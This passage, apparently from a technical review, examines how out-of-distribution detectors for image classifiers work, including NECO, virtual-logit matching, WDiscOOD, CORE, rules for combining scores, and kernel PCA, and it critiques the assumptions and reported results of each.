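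Under complete collapse, PCA with *k* = *C* − 1 finds the span of the centred class means, which is also the span of the classifier weights. The PCA residual space is therefore the same as the null space of the weights. For a ResNet-50 with 1,000 classes, this space has 1,049 dimensions, one more than the minimum in the earlier table. All ID features have the same component in this space, which comes from the overall mean.

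*MahaVar* notes that complete collapse takes prolonged training, although the same patterns appear earlier in training. *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (2025) adds that earlier layers also collapse to varying degrees, and that this compression may remove variety a network needs for new tasks.

None of the four properties concerns OOD features, so even a completely collapsed network could map an unfamiliar image onto a class mean.

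### NECO and the orthogonality assumption

Ben Ammar and colleagues therefore propose a fifth property. They suggest that the average OOD feature becomes perpendicular to every class mean as training advances:

$$\frac{\langle \mu_c,\mu_{\text{OOD}}\rangle}{\lVert\mu_c\rVert\,\lVert\mu_{\text{OOD}}\rVert}\to 0 \quad\text{for every class } c.$$

Their detector, NECO, measures the share of a feature's length inside the principal subspace of the training features:

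$$S_{\text{NECO}}(x) = -\frac{\lVert U^\top h\rVert}{\lVert h\rVert}.$$

NECO's score is NuSA's ratio with directions taken from PCA instead of the classifier weights. When both use the same origin, it ranks inputs exactly as the length-normalised PCA residual does, so NECO contributes a new explanation more than a new measurement. For transformers, Ben Ammar and colleagues multiply the ratio by the largest logit, partly because 768 dimensions are too few for full collapse with 1,000 classes. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* treats the logit factor as optional.

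To test the fifth property, they trained a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 and saved each network at regular intervals. For each saved network, they averaged the absolute cosine between the class means and the mean OOD feature, using CIFAR-100 and images of house numbers as OOD data. The average fell towards zero during training and ended lower for the transformer. For a pretrained transformer on ImageNet-1K, it was at most about 0.2 before fine-tuning and decreased slightly. The class means and the mean OOD feature were still some way from orthogonal, since a cosine of 0.2 corresponds to an angle of 78 degrees, while two random directions in 768 dimensions have an average absolute cosine of only about 0.03.

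A more serious limit is that the property describes only the mean of the OOD features. Suppose the principal subspace is the plane of the first two axes, and two OOD features are (5, 0, 1) and (−5, 0, 1). Their mean, (0, 0, 1), is perpendicular to the plane, but each feature has a ratio of 0.98, which NECO treats as a sign of in-distribution data. This example can't occur with features that follow a ReLU, because they can't be negative. If the mean of such OOD features were exactly perpendicular to the principal subspace, every feature would have to be perpendicular too, but the measured cosines only approach zero.

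Ben Ammar and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem has the same limit. It states that under collapse and the fifth property, the mean OOD feature has a ratio of zero for some *k*, while ID features do not. The proof relies on a false lemma that PCA projection keeps perpendicular vectors perpendicular. For example, (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, but both become 1 when projected onto the first axis. The claim about the mean holds without the lemma, because a vector perpendicular to every class mean is also perpendicular to any subspace spanned by the class means.

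### How much the ratio contributes

The results on ImageNet-1K show how much NECO depends on the largest logit. The table gives AUROC averaged over five OOD sets: ImageNet-O, Textures, iNaturalist, SUN and Places.

| Network | Largest logit alone | Ratio alone | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 92.99% | 91.51% | 94.05% |
| SwinV2-B | 76.75% | 78.31% | 80.56% |
| DeiT-B/16 | 75.86% | 60.10% | 77.44% |
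| ResNet-50 | 69.54% | 71.85% | 78.89% |

The product beat both the ratio and the largest logit on every network, so the ratio adds information. However, the ratio alone did worse than the largest logit on two of the four networks. ViT-B/16 was the only network on which the product had the highest AUROC of all the detectors tested, leading virtual-logit matching by 0.49 points. DeiT was trained partly to match another network's outputs, and Ben Ammar and colleagues suspect that this hindered collapse.

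The main results are also somewhat optimistic, because they use the best subspace size for each OOD test set. For ViT-B/16, the best size was 140 directions for ImageNet-O and 490 for iNaturalist. A deployed detector would need one size for all inputs. Ben Ammar and colleagues report that performance is fairly stable above a certain size, and suggest keeping 90% of the ID variance if the OOD data is unknown.

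The selected subspace sizes indicate that collapse was incomplete. For the ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the best sizes were 130 directions with CIFAR-100 as the OOD data and 250 with house numbers, whereas complete collapse would leave only nine. Useful information about ID features evidently extends well beyond the span of the class means.

On this kind of network, choosing the subspace from the weights or from the data made little difference. With CIFAR-10 as ID data, NECO averaged an AUROC of 91.27% and NuSA 90.71%, and with CIFAR-100 they averaged 79.42% and 79.38%. The plain PCA residual was much lower, at 83.14% and 59.23%. It doesn't divide by the feature's length, so normalisation may matter more here than the source of the subspace. However, the residual also used a different origin and number of directions. None of the three worked well when CIFAR-100 was ID and CIFAR-10 was OOD.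 NECO scored 70.26% on that pair, while the maximum softmax probability scored 75.35%.

### Whether more collapse helps

*Unpacking Softmax* offers some support for NECO's explanation. The 2025 study varied the temperature, which divides the logits before the softmax, when training a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100. A high temperature brought the mean OOD feature closer to perpendicular and improved NECO's detection. However, networks that detected OOD data better tended to generalise to it less well.

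Other papers question whether the angle is the right quantity to measure. *BootOOD* (2025) argues that strict angular separation is too strong an assumption and separates ID from OOD features by their length instead. *Breaking Semantic Hegemony* (2026) attributes detectors' failure on simple geometric images to collapse, which concentrates most of the feature variation in a few directions.

Ben Ammar and colleagues cite Haas, Yolland and Rabus (2023) as evidence that collapsed networks detect OOD data better, but *Beyond the Class Subspace* cites the same study as evidence that collapse makes ID and OOD features harder to separate. Both effects are possible, because collapse reduces the ordinary variation that obscures an unusual feature but can also remove the differences that would make an OOD feature unusual. *Beyond the Class Subspace* finds this loss especially severe in networks trained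 on a single domain. If the earlier layers have removed the difference between an OOD image and an ID image, neither the null space nor the PCA residual of the final feature can recover it.

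## Joining the residual with the logits

The logits measure how strongly an input resembles each known class, and the residual measures how much of the input's feature vector lies outside the subspace where ID features normally lie. Each can miss OOD inputs that the other detects, so several detectors combine them. The best known is virtual-logit matching (ViM), which Wang and colleagues built on their PCA residual.

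### Virtual-logit matching

ViM adds a class for inputs that belong to none of the known classes and computes its logit from the residual. It first moves the origin of the feature space to the point *o*, which removes the bias from the logits. It then computes the feature's residual *r* from a *k*-dimensional principal subspace through *o*.

The length of the residual can't serve directly as a logit, because the softmax exponentiates its inputs. A residual much smaller than the largest logit would have almost no effect. ViM therefore multiplies the length by a constant *α*, computed once from a sample of training images:

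$$\alpha = \frac{\sum_i \max_c \ell_c(x_i)}{\sum_i \lVert r(x_i)\rVert}.$$

With this choice, the virtual logit *α*‖*r*‖ has the same average over the training images as the largest real logit. ViM appends it to the real logits, applies the softmax, and uses the probability of the virtual class as the score:

$$p_0 = \frac{e^{\alpha\lVert r\rVert}}{e^{\alpha\lVert r\rVert}+\sum_c e^{\ell_c}}.$$

Dividing this probability by 1 − *p*₀ cancels the denominator, and taking the logarithm gives

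$$S_{\text{ViM}}(x) = \log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} = \alpha\lVert r\rVert - \log\sum_c e^{\ell_c}.$$

The left side always rises with *p*₀, so both versions rank inputs in the same order and have the same AUROC and FPR95. ViM is therefore the energy score plus a weighted residual.

Suppose the largest logit averages 10 over the training images and the residual averages 5, so *α* is 2. A test image with logits 10, 4 and 2 has a log-sum-exp of 10.003. If its residual is 3, the virtual logit is 6 and the virtual class gets a probability of about 0.02. A residual of 6 gives a virtual logit of 12 and a probability of about 0.88. Smaller logits also raise the score: with logits of 5, 4 and 2, a residual of 3 gives a probability of about 0.66.

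An ordinary training image with a largest logit of 10 and a residual of 5 gets a score of about 0.5, so the score is not the probability that the image is OOD. The threshold has to come from ID data, as for any other score.

The energy term can also detect an unfamiliar feature inside the principal subspace, where the residual is zero. *Energy-Aware NECO for Single-Pass Pixel-wise Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Segmentation* (2026) adds energy to NECO's ratio for this reason. The combined score, computed for every pixel of an image, did better than either the energy or the ratio alone.

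Adding the two terms can also hide a signal, because both depend on the length of the feature. The ordinary image has logits 10, 4 and 2 and a residual of 5. If its feature shrinks tenfold towards *o*, the logits become 1, 0.4 and 0.2 and the residual becomes 0.5. Energy alone would flag the shrunken feature, since the log-sum falls from 10.0 to 1.7. But the virtual logit also falls, from 10 to 1, and the virtual probability drops from 0.50 to 0.33, so ViM ranks the shrunken feature as more familiar than the original.

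### Results on ImageNet-1K

Wang and colleagues first tested ViM on BiT, with *k* = 1,000. The table gives AUROC for selected detectors. KL matching compares the predicted probabilities with the typical probabilities for each class.

| Score | OpenImage-O | Textures | iNaturalist | ImageNet-O | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 84.77% | 81.09% | 84.47% | 63.59% | 78.48% |
| KL matching | 88.96% | 86.92% | 92.95% | 65.68% | 83.63% |
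| Residual | 80.58% | 97.66% | 76.76% | 81.57% | 84.14% |
| ReAct | 88.94% | 90.64% | 91.45% | 67.07% | 84.53% |
| Mahalanobis | 83.10% | 97.33% | 85.70% | 80.37% | 86.62% |
| ViM | 91.54% | 98.92% | 89.30% | 83.87% | 90.91% |

ViM beat both of its components on every dataset, which suggests that energy and the residual often fail on different images. ViM's average FPR95 was 41.46%, compared with 53.34% for Mahalanobis. About half of its AUROC lead over Mahalanobis came from OpenImage-O, which Wang and colleagues created for the paper.

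On the vision transformer, ViM and Mahalanobis were almost level, with average AUROCs of 96.23% and 96.02%. Mahalanobis was slightly ahead on iNaturalist and ImageNet-O. This network had been pretrained on the much larger ImageNet-21K, which covers many more kinds of object, and most scores were close to their ceiling. On four further networks, ViM had the highest average AUROC each time, but it led Mahalanobis by only 0.22 to 1.95 points. On one of them, DeiT, ViM's FPR95 of 69.95% was worse than ODIN's 63.92%.

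Wang and colleagues also present ViM as much faster than Mahalanobis. With precomputed features for OpenImage-O, ViM took 1.49 seconds to score the dataset and Mahalanobis took 2,135 seconds. Most of that difference probably comes from the implementation, since Yang and colleagues later measured about 0.01 milliseconds per image for both methods on a GPU.

Wang and colleagues found that *k* matters little. They also tried multiplying *α* by various factors, where larger factors give the residual more influence. Leaving *α* unchanged worked best overall on both networks. They found it easy to tune *α* for one kind of OOD data but hard to improve the results on all datasets at once.

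The rule for *α* makes the averages of the two terms equal, but their influence on the ranking depends on how much they vary. If the standard deviation in the example is 0.5 for the residual and 3 for the largest logit, it is only 1 for the virtual logit, and the order of ID images depends mostly on energy. The rule also depends on the common level of the logits, which the training loss doesn't fix. Adding 5 to every logit raises the average largest logit from 10 to 15 and *α* from 2 to 3 if the residuals stay the same. The rule gave a good balance on two networks in the tests, but it doesn't guarantee one on others.

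### Why ViM came third on iNaturalist

On BiT, KL matching and ReAct both beat ViM on iNaturalist. Wang and colleagues suspect that the residual added little to the energy score there because iNaturalist images have small residuals (4.65 on average, against 8.16 for Textures).

The average residual explains only part of the pattern. ViM improved on energy by 20 points on ImageNet-O and by 7 on OpenImage-O, although the two datasets had nearly equal average residuals. Energy was unusually weak on ImageNet-O, which left more room for improvement.

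The problem lies more in BiT's features than in the plant images, since the residual alone had an AUROC of 98.57% on iNaturalist with the vision transformer. Wang and colleagues also compared ViM with MOS, which fine-tunes BiT on groups of related classes, with an extra "other" class in each group. MOS reached 98.15% on iNaturalist, but ViM was better on the other three datasets. This fits a second limit they acknowledge, that a detector without training can only use what the original network's features already contain.

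### WDiscOOD

ViM needs the logits of a trained classifier, which some image encoders lack. *WDiscOOD* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2023) replaces the logits with distances to class means. The method first whitens the features, rescaling them so that features of the same class vary equally in every direction. Linear discriminant analysis then finds the directions along which the class means differ most relative to the variation within classes.

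These directions span a discriminative subspace. Inside it, the detector measures the distance to the closest class mean, $D_{\text{class}}$. In the remaining directions, it measures the distance to the mean of all training features, $D_{\text{rest}}$. The score, with the sign turned, is

$$S_{\text{WDiscOOD}}(x) = D_{\text{class}}(x) + \alpha D_{\text{rest}}(x).$$

Chen and colleagues used 1,000 discriminative directions and *α* = 5 for a ResNet-50, and 500 directions and *α* = 1 for a vision transformer.

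WDiscOOD is closely related to the Mahalanobis score. After whitening, the ordinary distance to a class mean is the Mahalanobis distance. On the ResNet-50, the 1,000 directions contain all the class means once the overall mean is subtracted, so the squared Mahalanobis distance to the closest class is $D_{\text{class}}^2 + D_{\text{rest}}^2$. Both scores combine $D_{\text{class}}$ and $D_{\text{rest}}$, but WDiscOOD puts more weight on $D_{\text{rest}}$.

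The table shows average AUROC over six OOD sets for ImageNet-1K: the four that Wang and colleagues used, plus SUN and Places.

| Score | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 49.84% | 94.11% |
| PCA residual | 84.01% | 92.44% |
| ViM | 84.91% | 94.25% |
| $D_{\text{rest}}$ alone | 86.56% | 93.72% |
| Mahalanobis | 86.64% | 94.27% |
| WDiscOOD | 87.23% | 94.44% |

The energy score performed at chance on this ResNet-50, so ViM scored less than one point higher than its residual alone. A detector that didn't use the logits had an obvious advantage on that network. On the transformer, energy was informative, and the three best scores were within 0.2 points of each other.

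Chen and colleagues conclude that discriminant analysis gives a better residual than PCA. But their residual also uses whitened features, so the comparison doesn't isolate the choice of directions. Without whitening, FPR95 on the ResNet-50 rose from 49.86% to 74.56%.

Measured by FPR95, $D_{\text{class}}$ did better on iNaturalist, SUN and Places, while $D_{\text{rest}}$ did better on Textures, ImageNet-O and OpenImage-O. ViM's residual showed a similar divide between iNaturalist and Textures. WDiscOOD only slightly outperformed the next-best feature score on two encoders trained by comparing examples instead of predicting classes. It reached 90.89% against 90.35% for nearest-neighbour distance on one, and 75.74% against 75.31% for Mahalanobis distance on the other, CLIP, which learns to match images with captions.

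### CORE

CORE, by Yang and colleagues, keeps the energy score but uses the direction of a remainder instead of its length. If $\hat y$ is the predicted class, CORE removes the part of the feature along that class's weight vector:

$$h_\perp = h - \frac{h^\top w_{\hat y}}{\lVert w_{\hat y}\rVert^2}\,w_{\hat y}.$$

For each class, it averages the remainders of the training images and scales the result to length 1, giving a typical direction $m_c$. At test time it computes the cosine between $h_\perp$ and $m_{\hat y}$, which is high when the remainder points the way it usually does for that class. Energy and the cosine have different scales, so CORE converts each to a z-score by subtracting its ID mean and dividing by its ID standard deviation. With the sign turned, the score is

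$$S_{\text{CORE}}(x) = -\,z\!\left(\log\sum_c e^{\ell_c}\right) - z\!\left(\cos(h_\perp, m_{\hat y})\right).$$

Because CORE removes only one direction, $h_\perp$ can contain most of an ordinary feature. CORE also doesn't subtract the overall mean, so part of each typical direction comes from the average feature shared by all classes.

The logits of the other classes depend on the remainder, although Yang and colleagues describe it as what the classifier discards. Suppose two classes have weight vectors (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). The feature (5, 3, 4) has logits of 5 and 3, so the classifier predicts the first class and the remainder is (0, 3, 4). Changing the remainder to (0, −3, 4) lowers the second logit from 3 to −3 and the log-sum from 5.13 to 5.00. The effect on energy is small here because the largest logit dominates the sum, but it is larger when several classes have similar logits.

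They also argue that the two scores fail almost independently because their directions are perpendicular. The measured correlations are better evidence, since perpendicular vectors can still be statistically dependent. Among ID images, the correlation between the two scores was 0.06 to 0.08 on three of the five networks, 0.32 on a ResNet-50 and 0.49 on a Wide-ResNet.

The tests covered two networks trained on CIFAR-100 and three trained on ImageNet-1K, each with eight OOD sets. The tests also included two other combined scores. NNGuide multiplies energy by the similarity to neighbouring training features, and ComboOOD adds Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores. The table gives average AUROC in percent.

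| Score | ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | Wide-ResNet, CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50, ImageNet | ViT-B, ImageNet | Swin-B, ImageNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 80.3 | 77.2 | 82.0 | 79.3 | 84.0 | 80.6 |
| CORE's cosine alone | 75.3 | 76.3 | 84.3 | 82.3 | 88.2 | 81.3 |
| ViM | 80.3 | 78.5 | 82.4 | 77.4 | 89.6 | 81.6 |
| NNGuide | 81.5 | 79.0 | 85.9 | 80.0 | 88.8 | 83.0 |
| Mahalanobis++ | 81.1 | 80.9 | 82.5 | 84.1 | 89.3 | 83.6 |
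| ComboOOD | 87.7 | 85.1 | 76.7 | 71.2 | 81.7 | 80.5 |
| CORE | 82.1 | 80.8 | 86.7 | 84.3 | 90.7 | 84.9 |

CORE beat both of its components in all five settings. ViM came second on Swin-B but fell below energy on ViT-B, although it had beaten energy on the vision transformer that Wang and colleagues tested. The two groups evidently used different trained versions of that network, since energy's AUROC on iNaturalist was 98.66% in one paper and 87.4% in the other. ViM uses the PCA residual, although Yang and colleagues describe it as using the null space of the classifier weights.

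CORE's first place depends on how much training data the detectors could use. In the table, detectors for the three ImageNet networks could use only 1% of the training set, or about 13 images per class. This limit favors CORE, which needs little data because it estimates only one average direction per class. Yang and colleagues also report results with the full training set, where ComboOOD rises from 71.2% to 83.7% on ViT-B and from 76.7% to 82.4% on the ResNet-50. If we recompute the five-setting average with those figures, ComboOOD scores 85.8% and CORE 85.3%.

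Yang and colleagues say CORE is limited when OOD classes closely resemble the ID classes, because the remainders of both point in similar directions. With CIFAR-100 as ID data and CIFAR-10 as OOD data, CORE's AUROC on the ResNet-18 was 77.4%, below the energy score's 79.2%.

### What each way of combining scores assumes

ViM, WDiscOOD and CORE all add two scores. Adding works best when OOD inputs raise both. If the scores are independent Gaussian variables with equal variance, and OOD data shifts both by the same amount, no other way of combining them detects more OOD inputs at the same false alarm rate.

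Adding two scores can also cancel the evidence they carry. Magesh, Veeravalli and colleagues (2022), in *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, give an example with two independent scores that have mean 0 and variance 1 on ID data. If OOD data shifts one mean to 1 and the other to −1, the sum has the same distribution as on ID data, so a threshold with a 5% false alarm rate detects only 5% of OOD inputs.

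The alternative is to test each score separately using its p-value, the probability that an ID input gets a score at least as high as the one observed. The rule flags an input if the smaller p-value is at most 2.5% or both are at most 5%. In the example with opposite shifts, this detects about 17% of OOD inputs. When both means shift to 1, the sum detects more than this rule, about 41% against 32%, but nobody can tell which case applies without knowing the OOD data.

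Adding the two scores works only partly as the logical "or" that Yang and colleagues describe, in which either score can flag an input, because a very familiar value of one score can offset an unusual value of the other. In the ViM example with a residual of 6, raising the largest logit from 10 to 15 lowers the virtual probability from 0.88 to 0.05. A soft minimum of the two confidence scores, which follows the less confident one, is closer to a true "or". In Yang and colleagues' test, the soft minimum averaged 83.8% and the sum 84.9%, so letting the scores offset each other did not hurt average performance on those datasets.

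Multiplying positive scores, as PRISM does, is equivalent to adding their logarithms, so relative changes matter instead of absolute ones. *Multi-Method Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Rakotoarivony, 2025) gives a theoretical argument for products. It assumes that two confidence scores vary together at least as much on ID data as on OOD data, and concludes that the gap between the ID and OOD means is at least as large for their product as for either score alone. But this gap is a poor measure of detection, because multiplying a score by ten makes the gap ten times larger without changing how the inputs are ranked.

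His experiments support the combination better than the proof does. His detector combines ViM with an energy-based score and the distances to class means, and checks whether the logits and the closest class mean predict the same class. On BiT, the two predictions agreed for 74% of ImageNet-1K images but only 32% to 52% of the images in four OOD sets. The combined detector had an average FPR95 of 27.57% on those sets, about 6 points lower than the best existing method's.

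Scores also need a common scale before a detector adds them. ViM matches their means, and CORE matches their means and standard deviations. Dadalto, Alberge and colleagues (2024) object in *Combine and Conquer* that two scores can have the same mean and standard deviation but very differently shaped distributions. If one has a long tail on ID data, its extreme values can dominate the sum. They replace each score with its p-value, estimated from its rank among ID scores. For example, if 12 of 999 held-out ID images have a residual at least as large as the test image's, a common estimate of the p-value is (12 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.013.

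Fisher's method, a standard way to combine independent p-values, adds their logarithms. For two p-values of 0.06, it gives 0.024, which raises an alarm at the 5% level although neither score would alone. If the second score duplicates the first, the correct combined value is still 0.06, so treating them as independent produces too many false alarms. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) shows that dependence also invalidates Fisher's method in a related setting, where the p-values belong to different test inputs but come from the same held-out data. Two scores computed from one image are usually correlated, so Dadalto and colleagues add a correction.

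Magesh and colleagues adjust the thresholds of the separate tests so that the false alarm rate stays below a chosen limit, however the scores depend on each other. No comparable guarantee is possible for the share of OOD inputs detected, because that share depends on which OOD inputs arrive.

All these rules treat every input the same way. *TriScore* adjusts the weights for each input according to how far each score exceeds a threshold set on ID data. If only one score is unusually high, the combined score then depends mainly on that one, whereas an equal-weight average would dilute it.

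## Kernel PCA and curved subspaces

Adding a second score can make up for what a flat subspace misses. Kernel PCA instead replaces the flat subspace with a curved one.

Suppose the ID features form a ring of radius 1 in a plane, and an OOD feature lies at the centre. For any line or plane, the residual of the average of several points is at most the average of their residuals. The centre is the average of the ring, so some ring point has a residual at least as large as the centre's, and no threshold can accept the whole ring and reject the centre. With PCA, the centre's residual is zero because the centre is the mean of the ring.

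### Flattening the ring

Mapping each point (*a*, *b*) to the three numbers (*a*², *b*², √2*ab*) makes the ring easy to fit. Every ring point satisfies *a*² + *b*² = 1, so the mapped ring lies in a plane, and ordinary PCA with two components finds that plane. The centre maps to (0, 0, 0), which is 0.71 away from the plane.

PCA needs only the inner products between points, and these often take much less computation than the map itself. For this map, the inner product of two mapped points (*a*, *b*) and (*a*′, *b*′) is (*aa*′ + *bb*′)². A function *k*(*x*, *y*) that returns the inner product of two mapped points is a kernel, and using it in place of the map is the kernel trick. In this section, *k* stands for the kernel and *q* for the number of components.

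Kernel PCA first computes the kernel for every pair of the *N* training points. It then centres the values, which has the same effect as subtracting the mean of the mapped points:

$$k_c(x,y) = k(x,y) - \frac1N\sum_i k(x,x_i) - \frac1N\sum_i k(x_i,y) + \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i,j}k(x_i,x_j).$$

The centred values for the training points form an *N* × *N* matrix. Let $a_m$ be its *m*-th eigenvector, with length 1, and $\eta_m$ the eigenvalue. The coordinate of a new point along the *m*-th component is

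$$\varphi_m(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\eta_m}}\sum_i a_{m,i}\,k_c(x_i,x).$$

Dividing by the square root gives each component a length of 1 in the mapped space, a normalisation that Hoffmann (2005) derives in his thesis. The squared reconstruction error is then

$$e(x) = k_c(x,x) - \sum_{m=1}^{q}\varphi_m(x)^2.$$

This formula applies the Pythagorean shortcut from linear PCA to mapped points. The first term is the squared distance from the mean, and the sum is the part of that squared distance inside the subspace. The section *Cylindrical potential* of the same thesis gives the error in this form.

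### What a Gaussian kernel changes

The most common choice is the Gaussian kernel,

$$k(x,y) = e^{-\lVert x-y\rVert^2/(2\sigma^2)},$$

where *σ* is the kernel width. It equals 1 when the two points coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The corresponding map has infinitely many dimensions, so here the kernel trick is essential.

Kernel PCA with a Gaussian kernel can detect features that lie far from the training data but within the principal subspace, which linear PCA misses. As a point moves away from the training data in any direction, its kernel values with all the training points approach zero. Its reconstruction error then approaches a constant of at least 1, whereas the average error of the training points is always below 1. Because the constant is the same in every direction, the score can't rank two inputs that are both far away.

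Whether a point counts as far depends on *σ*. The table shows the squared errors for the ring with two components, assuming training points cover the ring densely.

| Width *σ* | On the ring | At radius 1.16 | At the centre | Far away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.88 | 1.01 | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.94 | 1.21 |
| 5 | 0.0004 | 0.0008 | 0.0008 | 1.96 |

At a width of 0.5, the centre has about twice the error of a ring point, and a point slightly outside the ring has only slightly more error than one on it. At 0.1, the detector scores a point slightly off the ring almost as high as a distant one. With fewer training points, it would also flag ID points that fall in the gaps between them.

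At a width of 5, the centred kernel is close to the ordinary inner product divided by *σ*² over the whole ring. The errors then approach those of linear PCA, which are zero everywhere in the plane when *q* = 2. A ring point with a little noise can score as high as the centre. Two more components would fix this by lowering the error on the ring to about 0.000003 while leaving the error at the centre at 0.0008. The best width therefore depends on the number of components.

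### Hoffmann's novelty detector

Heiko Hoffmann proposed this error as a detection score in *Kernel PCA for novelty detection* (2007). It is closely related to density estimation. If *q* = 0, the error is just the squared distance from the mean of the mapped points, the quantity defined in *Spherical potential*, another section of his thesis. For a Gaussian kernel it equals

$$e(x) = \text{constant} - \frac2N\sum_i k(x,x_i).$$

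The average of the kernel values is proportional to the Parzen estimate of the density at *x*, which is the sum of small Gaussian bumps centered on the training points. With no components, the detector therefore ranks points by estimated density.

Keeping components lowers the error of points that fit the overall shape of the data, even where the density is modest. In the ring example with a width of 0.5, the density score is 0.79 on the ring and 0.94 at the centre. Keeping two components lowers the error on the ring to 0.44 and leaves the error at the centre unchanged.

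Hoffmann tested the method on two-dimensional point sets and two real datasets, handwritten digits and breast-cancer cell samples, and reported competitive performance. The website for *Kernel PCA for novelty detection* provides the five point sets, which include a spiral, a noisy sine curve, and a combination of a ring, a line and a square. The accompanying code takes the width, the number of components, and the number of training points to leave outside the boundary. The last number sets the threshold, much as accepting 95% of ID inputs does.

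### Replacing the kernel matrix

The size of the kernel matrix grows with the square of the number of training images. For the 1,281,167 training images of ImageNet-1K, the matrix would have about 1.6 trillion entries and take up 6.6 terabytes in single precision. Scoring an image would also require comparing it with every training image.

Fang and colleagues avoid the matrix by computing the map, or an approximation of it, and then running ordinary PCA on the mapped features. Their simplest detector is the PCA on features scaled to length 1 described earlier, which is PCA with a cosine kernel because the inner product of two scaled features is the cosine of the angle between them. Their second detector applies a Gaussian kernel to the scaled features. The squared distance between two vectors of length 1 is 2 − 2 cos *θ*, so this "cosine-Gaussian" kernel also depends only on the angle. They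 chose the Gaussian kernel because the nearest-neighbour detector of Sun and colleagues works well with distances between scaled features.

To approximate the Gaussian kernel, they use random Fourier features, a method by Rahimi and Recht. It draws *M* random vectors $\omega_i$ from a Gaussian distribution with variance 1/*σ*² in each coordinate, and *M* random angles $u_i$ between 0 and 2π. The new features of a vector *z* are

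$$\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{M}}\,\cos(\omega_i^\top z + u_i), \qquad i = 1,\dots,M.$$

The inner product of two such feature vectors is an average of terms 2 cos(*A*) cos(*B*), which equal cos(*A* − *B*) + cos(*A* + *B*). The second cosine averages to zero because the angles are random, which leaves the first, cos(*ω*ᵀ(*z* − *z*′)), whose average is exactly the Gaussian kernel. With *M* random features, the error is typically on the order of 1/√*M*, or roughly 0.02 for the 4,096 features that Fang and colleagues use with a ResNet-50.

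The table gives AUROC for a ResNet-50 with standard training on ImageNet-1K.

| Score | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear PCA | 52.01% | 44.86% | 45.19% | 87.77% | 57.46% |
| PCA, cosine kernel | 83.41% | 79.93% | 73.83% | 98.29% | 83.86% |
| Nearest neighbour | 86.47% | 80.72% | 75.76% | 97.07% | 85.01% |
| Energy | 89.95% | 85.89% | 82.86% | 85.99% | 86.17% |
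| PCA, cosine-Gaussian kernel | 89.32% | 83.74% | 78.91% | 98.14% | 87.53% |

The cosine-Gaussian detector beat nearest-neighbour distance on all four datasets. Energy beat the detector on three of them, so the detector's higher average comes entirely from the fourth, Textures. On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the detector averaged 94.95% over five OOD sets, compared with 94.15% for nearest-neighbour distance and 91.20% for the cosine kernel.

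Kernel PCA has a clearer advantage in speed and storage. Fang and colleagues measured 0.086 milliseconds per image for the cosine-Gaussian detector, about 180 times as fast as nearest-neighbour search, and 29 MiB of storage. That storage figure covers only the projection matrix and the mean, and the random vectors take another 32 MiB in single precision. Their later, extended paper reports 0.464 milliseconds and 93 MiB for the same number of random features, still far below the figures for nearest-neighbour search.

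### Curvature or length?

Fang and colleagues attribute the failure of linear PCA to nonlinear structure in the features, but their ablation suggests that feature length was the larger problem. Dividing the features by their length raised average AUROC by 26.4 points and lowered FPR95 by 26.0. The Gaussian kernel raised average AUROC by another 3.7 points and lowered FPR95 by another 9.8. Dividing by length is technically nonlinear, but the detector then fits an ordinary flat subspace to the scaled features.

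The Gaussian kernel's contribution also depends on the network and on the score it is combined with. On a ResNet-50 trained with a contrastive loss, it raised average AUROC only from 92.24% to 92.86%. When the kernel PCA score was fused with energy by Guan and colleagues' method, replacing the cosine kernel with the cosine-Gaussian one cut FPR95 by about 14 points, to 32.65%. With ReAct, the same change cut FPR95 by only about 2 points, to 17.68%.

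In the extended paper, Fang and colleagues argue that length matters because ID and OOD features of different lengths have means that are far apart, so subtracting the ID mean from OOD features distorts the projection. But a shift in the mean should by itself make OOD features easier to detect, unless the shift lies inside the principal subspace. Guan and colleagues' explanation, that shorter features have smaller residuals, fits the results better.

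A Gaussian kernel without length normalisation had an average AUROC of 50.60%, about chance. Fang and colleagues conclude that the cosine kernel is indispensable. But a wide Gaussian kernel approaches linear PCA, so with a suitable width it should reach about 57%, apart from the approximation error. The results were at chance on all four datasets, as they would be if the kernel were much too narrow for the unscaled features. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how well a tuned Gaussian kernel would work on its own.

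The extended paper repeats this test with a different approximation and reports an average FPR95 of 38.15% and an average AUROC of 35.44%. These figures can't both be right, because an FPR95 of 38.15% means that about 62% of OOD inputs score higher than at least 95% of ID inputs, so the AUROC must be at least about 59%.

Some kinds of curvature also made detection worse. The cosine kernel alone averaged 83.86%. With random features, a polynomial kernel on the scaled features averaged 77.95%, and a Laplacian kernel, which uses the sum of absolute differences instead of the squared distance, averaged 80.60%.

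Fang and colleagues also compared their maps with a version that uses the kernel matrix, on 5,000 CIFAR-10 training images, and found that the matrix version detected OOD images less well. With the cosine kernel, the two versions should give the same errors because they describe the same subspace. The results probably differ because the formula for the matrix version leaves out the division by $\sqrt{\eta_m}$, so a discarded direction with an eigenvalue of 0.01 counts for only a tenth of what it should. With a Gaussian kernel, the formula also ignores the part of a mapped point that no combination of training points can reproduce, so a point far from all the training data would get an error close to zero. The comparison is therefore not evidence that explicit maps detect OOD inputs better than the exact kernel error.

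### Landmarks chosen by energy

Random Fourier features take no account of the data. In the extended paper, Fang and colleagues replace them with the Nyström method, which builds the map from a small set of training points called landmarks. For a scaled feature *z*, the detector computes the vector **k**(*z*) of kernel values with each landmark. If the kernel matrix of the landmarks factorises as *VΛVᵀ*, the new features are

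$$\Phi(z) = \Lambda^{-1/2}V^\top \mathbf{k}(z).$$

The inner products of these features equal the kernel exactly between landmarks and approximate it elsewhere.

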